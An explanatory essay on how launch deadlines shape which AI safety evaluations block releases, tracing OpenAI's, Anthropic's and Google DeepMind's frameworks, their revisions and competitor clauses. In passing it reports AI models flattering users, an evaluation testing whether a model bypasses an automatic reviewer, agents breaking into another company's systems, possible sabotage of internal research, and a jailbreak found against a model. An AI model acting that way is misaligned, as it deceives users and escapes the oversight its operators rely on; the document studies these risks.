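# How release deadlines shape which evaluation results count as blocking

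## How an evaluation result can stop a release

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they release it. Many of the tests measure how useful the model is. Others measure how dangerous it is, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it breaks into computer systems without permission. Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules under which a bad enough result delays the release until the company has dealt with the problem. The same companies also choose the release date, sometimes before the last results are in.

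Each company's rules are called a safety framework. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act, usually by adding safeguards such as filters against misuse, limits on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the safeguards are not ready, the release should wait. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, reports a commitment of this sort in nine of twelve published policies, all except those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

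The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but still lets each developer define its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document to match that law and the European Union's code of practice.

### Blocking and tracking evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful. ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), gives a model known software flaws and scores whether it can turn them into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100%. OpenAI distrusted the score because material about the flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did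 far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, regardless of what it can do. In one OpenAI evaluation, an automatic reviewer rejects one of the model's commands partway through an office task. The model can then stop, look for a safer route, try a similar command again, or exploit a weak setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer.

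The two results call for different responses. Security teams will pay for skill at finding software flaws, so a company whose model can do this will usually keep the skill and restrict who can use it. Working around a refused permission is a fault, and filtering users' requests does not prevent it. The company has to retrain the model, or monitor its actions and stop it when it does this.

A company's procedure determines whether an evaluation result can stop a release. A bad result on a blocking evaluation should stop or delay the release until someone fixes the problem. With a tracking evaluation, the company records and reports the result but releases the model regardless. OpenAI made this distinction publicly in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the "blocking evaluations" are safety tests,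 mostly about direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident invention) and deception, but it had used those tests "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". If a model had deceived people more often than its predecessor, that result would not by itself have delayed the launch.

OpenAI promised in the same post to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as blocking concerns, even where it had only rough measures or testers' impressions. It did not say how much deception would block a release. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". So a test can move from tracking to blocking without any change to the test, and nothing prevents it from moving back. When a blocking label has no number attached, the decision also depends largely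 on the judgement of the people making it at the time.

### The last weeks before a launch

A model first learns from a huge body of text and other data. Then, in post-training, the company shows the model good answers, and afterwards rates the model's own answers and adjusts it towards the ones that rate well. Engineers save versions of the model at particular points in training, called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers can use such a version to see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

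Testing starts before training ends. OpenAI (2024) described using weaknesses in earlier checkpoints of GPT-4o to build tests for later ones. This saves time, but a result from an early checkpoint applies strictly to that checkpoint, because more training can change the behaviour. Anthropic's published figures for Mythos 5.1 come from final snapshots unless it notes otherwise.

Employees get the model before the public does, and a developer may review it before giving them access. Anthropic did this for the first time in February 2026, when it ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 1* of an outside summary of that model's safety report. Internal use can also reveal problems that formal tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built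 for long tasks. Staff saw failures that none of the existing pre-release evaluations had captured, and OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on them.

Outside testing starts at about the same time. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, but it also gives outside testers different versions of a model and uses their findings in the launch decision. Selected customers may try the model too. Meanwhile, engineers build the misuse filters and monitoring, and red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to get past them.

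The company then reports the results in a system card (also called a model card), the safety report it publishes with the model. The Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI dated the GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026, the day of the launch, so most readers first saw the full evidence after the company had decided to release the model. OpenAI amended the card on three later dates that month. One change corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had run with the wrong configuration.

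At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, makes the recommendation. OpenAI says this advice can range from approving the release to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer judges the risk after the evaluations and staff comments, according to the outside summary's page on the *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework assigned approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. OpenAI's written arrangement is the clearest. Under it, the people who have studied the results most closely cannot stop a release on their own and must persuade executives who also answer for sales.

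The release itself may be staged. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The whole process, from evaluation to release, can happen fast. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, confirmed on 1 September that it had, and released the model two days later.

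### Where a ship date comes from

The most visible source of deadline pressure is a rival. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that he was moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying other projects, including advertising. Within days, 9to5Mac relayed a report from The Verge that OpenAI would release its answer, GPT-5.2, on 9 December, sooner than expected. It came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

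Conferences also fix release dates, because they have a venue and an audience and don't move when a test goes badly. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story, noted that the company was about to hold its developer conference in San Francisco, where it has usually presented new products.

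Competition for customers can also add pressure to release. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reported that several companies, including Shopify and Zoom, had been trying GPT-5.2 for some weeks before its launch. Kahn also reported that Anthropic had by some figures overtaken OpenAI among business customers, with coding as its strong point. If buyers can switch, a company may lose contracts each week that its product is the weaker one. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described that later launch, too, as a competitive move to regain the initiative.

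Fixing a fault becomes more disruptive as the release date approaches, mainly because the schedule has less slack. Suppose a fault takes two weeks of retraining to fix and another week to retest. If the company finds it ten weeks before launch, the repair fits into the schedule. If it finds the same fault in the final week, the launch slips by at least two weeks, customers wait and the company has no product to show at the conference, even though the fault is no more dangerous. The final version of the model exists only near the end, so the most important results tend to arrive when acting on them is most disruptive.

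Releasing a faulty model can also lead to withdrawn updates, lost trust, and sometimes real harm. But these consequences are uncertain and come later, whereas those of a missed launch are certain and immediate. Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training after AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". The extra monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

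### Four points at which a deadline can act

Stopping the release of a dangerous model depends on a written rule, a measurement, an interpretation of the result and a response. A deadline can affect any of them.

The company can change the written rule before a model triggers it. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it added a competitor clause, which lets it relax its own requirements if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" in such a case. This kind of rewrite is public, and readers can still compare the new text with the old.

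The measurement is harder to check from outside. Bringing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, takes better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts, and sometimes further training. With less time, testers do less of it, and the score comes out lower. In a report, a low score from a rushed test looks the same as a low score from a thorough one. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 update that it would need "additional time for safety testing before major launches". Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to full elicitation.

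Many results are unclear even when nobody hurried, and someone has to decide what they mean. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the critical level for Astra, and it took that doubt as grounds for stricter monitoring. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and the people in it were simulated. Both readings are defensible, but calling a result inconclusive would be convenient for a company that wanted to keep its release date. The room for judgement is also growing. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was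 "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Even when everyone agrees that a model has crossed a threshold, the company still has to decide how to respond. It can wait, cancel, add safeguards or restrict access. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then shipped it with new safeguards and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to the outside summary, the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required that decision, so a company can also hold back a model when its own policy doesn't require it. Near a deadline, added safeguards are attractive because they may allow the company to keep its release date.

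Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of deadline pressure. They do not attend launch meetings, so they rely mostly on documents, dates and testimony, each open to more than one reading. The dates suggest that GPT-5.2 was a hurried answer to Google. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* adds that some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release for more development, though that does not imply that a safety test had failed. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. Simo said the company had been building the model for many months and customers had already had it for several weeks. This is good evidence that the model existed before the code red memo, but it does not settle whether OpenAI would have launched it later without the code red.

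Documents have the same weakness. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several of the model's published figures after posting the launch announcement. The numbers were evidently not final on launch day, but outsiders can't tell from the changes alone whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for another week.

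## What the published thresholds require, and when companies rewrote them

Old versions of the safety frameworks are still public and dated, so a change to the written rules leaves better evidence than the other ways a deadline can affect which results block a release. Most thresholds in these frameworks only delay a release until certain safeguards are ready. OpenAI's highest threshold requires the company to stop developing the model. Some of Anthropic's now require it only to publish a risk assessment and work on a list of projects.

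### The rules in December 2026

OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

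Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Only its own plans bind it, and they vary considerably in strength. If a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least the protections it already has, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters against misuse, limits on access, attacks on its own filters to find gaps, and security for the model's weights.

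The plan commits Anthropic to much less for AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, such as the training of their own successors, and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic will describe their abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It recommends that the industry make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. This threshold therefore works much like a tracking evaluation. When a model crosses it, Anthropic must publish a description, but the release can go ahead.

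Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait if rivals are close and at least one is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell,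 even though commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in those cases.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches one goes on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Its September 2025 version kept the safety-case review and extended it to some large-scale internal uses.

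| Threshold | Trigger | Required consequence | Who decides | Permitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A large boost to a known route to severe harm | Safeguards before release | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse it | Competitor clause |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new kind of route to severe harm | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | Competitor clause |
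| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Existing protections or better | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Specific measures may change if they stay as robust |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace the research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, with published reports | The same; board and trust must approve if the case leans on rivals' risk | No duty to delay outside the two competitor situations |
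| Google DeepMind (2025) | A Critical Capability Level | An approved safety case before general release | Corporate governance bodies | Adoption may depend on other developers |

The "trust" in the table is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect part of its board.

Mostly the same people apply the thresholds and can change them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed revision and the leadership decides, as with a launch. The leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it can announce a looser rule and apply it on the same day.

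### What OpenAI's Critical level demands

OpenAI's table of thresholds contains the strictest requirement in any of the three frameworks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard in April 2025, so if a model reached Critical first, work would stop while OpenAI decided what would be enough.

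OpenAI controls how the halt ends. Read literally, the sentence requires only that the company specify the standard. Other passages require the safeguards themselves, which must sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Taken together, the passages mean that OpenAI must stop, write the standard and build the safeguards it calls for before resuming. The framework sets no minimum length for the stop, and no outsider has to agree that the standard is high enough. A company with a launch planned could finish these steps quickly, and if it had prepared the safeguards in advance, it might not have to pause at all. OpenAI says it will start on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Early preparation is desirable, so a very short halt would not necessarily be an evasion.

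The word "development" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), allowed safety work on a model to continue under a restriction. That is sensible, but much of post-training improves safety and usefulness together, so someone has to decide which runs count as safety work.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any model reached Critical, but the April 2025 version still seems to be in force. The document that OpenAI published for legal purposes in May 2026 did not replace it, since OpenAI called the framework "the foundation" of its approach. If OpenAI released no revision before GPT-6 Astra crossed the Critical threshold for hacking, it reached that level under a version it had expected to update first.

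### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Under the simpler rule in its 2023 beta framework, OpenAI was to grade each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It was to do this once before safeguards and once after, using the same tests. It could release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that grade was high or below. A model graded high before safeguards could still be released if the safeguards lowered its grade to medium.

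On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with the present version. It dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in how it ran the framework. It also stopped regrading the model after adding safeguards, a method it called "flawed". There is a good technical reason for stopping, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous skills but still have those skills, and an attacker who gets past the refusals can use them all. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, for example by measuring how hard the refusals are to defeat and how fast monitors catch a malicious user.

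The drawback of the new rule is that it is vaguer. Under the beta, a reader could ask what grade the safeguarded model had received. Now the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the risk is "sufficiently" small, and the framework gives examples of evidence without saying how much is enough. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this complaint about the safeguards against misuse, saying that the directions are fine but it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The essay also calls the High threshold for hacking vague and objects that it depends on automation, since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it replaces them. It is fairly relaxed about misuse of models that stay on the company's servers, because the company can withdraw them once small-scale misuse appears.

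OpenAI lowered the critical threshold for hacking and raised the one for self-improvement. In the beta, a model was critical at hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires only that it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which makes the rule stricter because a less capable model can meet it. For self-improvement, the beta counted a model as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 version requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI removed its persuasion thresholds, saying that the problem needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that its rules for ChatGPT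 already banned political manipulation.

Some of the changes tie more of the required testing to the launch. The beta required new tests before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power (raw computing adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The 2025 version requires tests before each deployment, and adds a checkpoint during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify one. OpenAI cited its pace of release as a reason for redesigning the safety process. It said it could now release better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that suited the faster pace, with slower expert studies as a check.

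OpenAI also lowered the priority of safety drills, a precaution against deadline pressure. The beta had promised drills at least once a year, partly to see how the company's responses held up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". In the 2025 changelog, OpenAI favoured continuous attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses. Those attacks can reveal a weak filter, but they don't show whether executives would hold back a product after a bad result.

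OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a tightening, with a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and "stronger requirements" for what counts as minimising them. That is partly true of how the revision handles safeguards. OpenAI published it one day after releasing GPT-4.1 and one day before releasing o3 and o4-mini.

### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

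Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The revision most often tied to a launch is one of the shortest. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote that defined which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop.

ASL-3 security is meant to prevent the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Someone who has the weights can run the model without any filters, and the company cannot take them back. The earlier text of the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the direction of a capable foreign government. Anthropic later extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, a change its public page called a "minor revision".

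Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. In biology, ASL-3 addressed the danger of many people gaining access to an unfiltered model, and a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the filters on almost any request) was more likely to cause that than theft. Few employees could steal the model's weights, so they added little to the total risk. For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic worried that AI systems would sabotage its internal work, which doesn't require theft.

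This argument is reasonable about likelihood but weaker about consequences. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but not a stolen copy of the model, and one insider who leaks the weights can give access to the large number of users who are the concern in the first part of the argument. The changelog also gives no reason for making the change that week. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, so the company had to meet within eight days a standard that had previously been a plan for the future.

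On 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the same launch, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its first ASL-3 model was approaching, so keeping the commitment would have meant having tests for ASL-4. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neatly grouped levels, so a commitment based on levels added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

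Some of the looser rules came from experience with deadlines that were too tight. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It said the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. The safety policy itself had set this deadline, and relaxing it could well have improved the measurements.

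### How the commitment to pause ended

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0, a complete rewrite published on 24 February 2026.

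*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces an escape clause through the policy's earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in the second version was much broader. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own and would then press the US government to act.

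Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if rivals were lax. The rewritten policy starts from a lower level, which the company raises if rivals raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The starting point matters a lot because good evidence about a rival's safeguards is scarce. When Anthropic is uncertain about those safeguards, the stronger requirement no longer binds it.

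Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out by the time the results came in. Governments had been slow to act, and some protections at the higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* relays a blunter statement to Business Insider, in which the company cited "heightened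 competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had blocked a release, and says in the same passage as this argument that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund report that incentives were another reason for the rewrite. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it. With milder consequences, the company can be more candid. This is probably the best argument for the rewrite, and it applies to any blocking evaluation, because severe consequences make it more tempting to conclude that a bad result wasn't bad. But a result with no consequences doesn't restrain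 a company, even if the company reports it candidly.

Anthropic's own account of the old policy suggests that the restraint worked. The company called the policy an "internal forcing function" because it turned safeguards into requirements for launching a model, and credited it with the filters against chemical and biological misuse that the company built to comply with ASL-3. The rewrite replaces part of the old policy with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and says are not hard commitments. Missing a goal does not delay a launch, though it may embarrass the company.

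In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic likelier to release models with unacceptable risks, and that admitting high risk while releasing a model will not show the world that the company takes the danger seriously, as a pause would have. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise it would not keep. They also credit the Risk Reports, which cover some models in internal use and explain why the company went ahead, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection.

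Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Crossing it required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out this threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It still published a report that day on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, which did much of the work an affirmative case would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, and with it the duty to do this work again. It kept only a higher threshold, for AI that compresses two years of progress into one.

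Anthropic has since adjusted the surviving threshold twice. In April 2026 it specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, which is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

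In November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus filed on 10 November, and found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models, and judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold triggers the security projects, the monitoring of internal AI work and the reports, but does not require a pause.

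Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway on 30 November, so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the new measures, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for going slowly enough to steer. Since April 2026, the company's policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause when no rule requires it. Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, without showing that it has met any standard.

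### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's rewrite rest on a similar idea, that what matters is marginal risk, or how much one company's model adds to the existing danger. Suppose a rival releases a weakly filtered model that can help make a biological weapon. A would-be attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's stronger filters then prevent few attacks, but they still annoy legitimate researchers, slow launches and send customers to the rival. On this view, weakening the filters to match the rival's adds little to the total risk, and refusing to do so mostly hurts the more careful developer.

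Under OpenAI's own conditions for using the clause, it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. These are real limits, and the announcement would be embarrassing enough to discourage casual use.

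A second route has no such conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. A lax competitor can therefore make OpenAI's ordinary safeguards look more adequate without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

GovAI's reply, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, accepts marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, for instance when a company compares its model with a world without AI. It objects to using a competitor as the baseline. A company would find it very difficult to measure what a rival's model can do, or to be sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker, since some of them may not be visible from outside. It may therefore lower its own protections because of a mistaken comparison.

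Even when the company is right about its rival, its own release can add to some risks. The attacker in the example needs only one badly guarded model, so a second may change little, but each company's accidents add to the total. If chatbots give dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, one company with a billion conversations will produce about 1,000 such answers, and two will produce about 2,000. GovAI's examples of such accidents are bad health advice and help with suicide. OpenAI's clause applies only to its tracked categories of severe harm, which excludes most accidents of this kind, so the objection is stronger against competitor clauses in general than against OpenAI's wording.

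The paper's other objection, which applies directly to OpenAI, is that one company's retreat can lead several others to retreat at once, or standards can fall in steps too small for anyone to notice. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards to just above those of its most careless competitor, a third company with a similar clause can point to two weakly guarded models to justify lowering its own, and each company may truthfully say that it added little risk.

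The company would also be making this decision at a bad time, because a competitor clause becomes relevant just after a rival's release, when the pressure to respond quickly is highest. Carefully testing the rival's model and working out which safeguards protect it would probably take weeks, and the company might then find that it cannot use the clause. A company in a hurry therefore has a strong incentive to accept a weak comparison.

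Anthropic's version instead requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report if a claim about relative risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to publish its comparison with competitors if it thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on that comparison. These safeguards let people who do not run the launch see the argument, but do not give them better information about rivals than the executives have.

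### What the dates can prove

Several of these revisions came close to a release, but frequent launches make that timing weaker evidence that the release caused them. If a company ships a model every 30 days, more than a quarter of all dates fall in the eight days before a launch, so even a revision timed at random would often land there. Anthropic released models less often than that in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February and Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, 87 days later, and the company revised its policy twice in between. If it had picked both revision dates at random, the chance of at least one landing in the last eight days would have been about one in six, which is low enough to be worth noting but far too high to establish that the release caused a revision.

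Revisions would cluster just before releases whether companies were honestly correcting their rules or loosening them for convenience. In the weeks before a launch, staff have to apply abstract rules to a specific model, and they discover that a definition is unclear or that a requirement makes no sense. A company that finds such a fault should fix it before the launch, since otherwise it must either follow a bad rule or break it. The timing of a revision is therefore less informative than whether it removed a requirement that the next model would have had to meet.

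OpenAI's April 2025 revision looks less suspicious by that test than its date suggests. OpenAI published it the day before releasing o3, but wrote in the new framework that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, even without safeguards. If so, o3 would also have passed under the 2023 rules, and OpenAI did not need the revision to release it. According to OpenAI, the faster pace of launches still shaped the new text.

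Anthropic's May 2025 change looks worse. It narrowed a requirement eight days before that requirement came into force for a released model, making compliance easier. But there is no evidence that Anthropic could not have met the earlier wording. If its security already stopped the insiders whom the amendment excluded from the requirement, the amendment made no practical difference to the launch. If it did not, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4, restrict it or break its own policy without the amendment. Anthropic's stated reasons don't show which case is true, because they concern only whether the protection was necessary.

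Competition, which Anthropic itself cited, explains the February 2026 rewrite better than any single release date does. Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale, and a rewrite on that scale presumably took longer than the two weeks since Anthropic had said that the research threshold was hard to rule out. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was clearly on the way, but Anthropic later chose to hold it back from general release. Anthropic expected many launches at which stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage, and before the first of them it withdrew its promise to stop.

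## How a shorter testing period changes the measured result

A company can keep its threshold unchanged and still get a more reassuring result by testing for less time. Testers usually start with no direct evidence that a new model is dangerous and gather any such evidence during testing, so they have less to report if they stop early.

A short test can prove that a model or its safeguards can fail, since one clear failure is enough, but it is poor evidence of safety. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Finding none in those six hours would have shown very little about whether the safeguards were sound.

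### Rare failures

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, they can find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is about 5% after 60 runs without a failure and 1% after 300. Halving the number of runs doubles the failure rate that such a result cannot exclude. At a 1% failure rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail on 10,000 of them.

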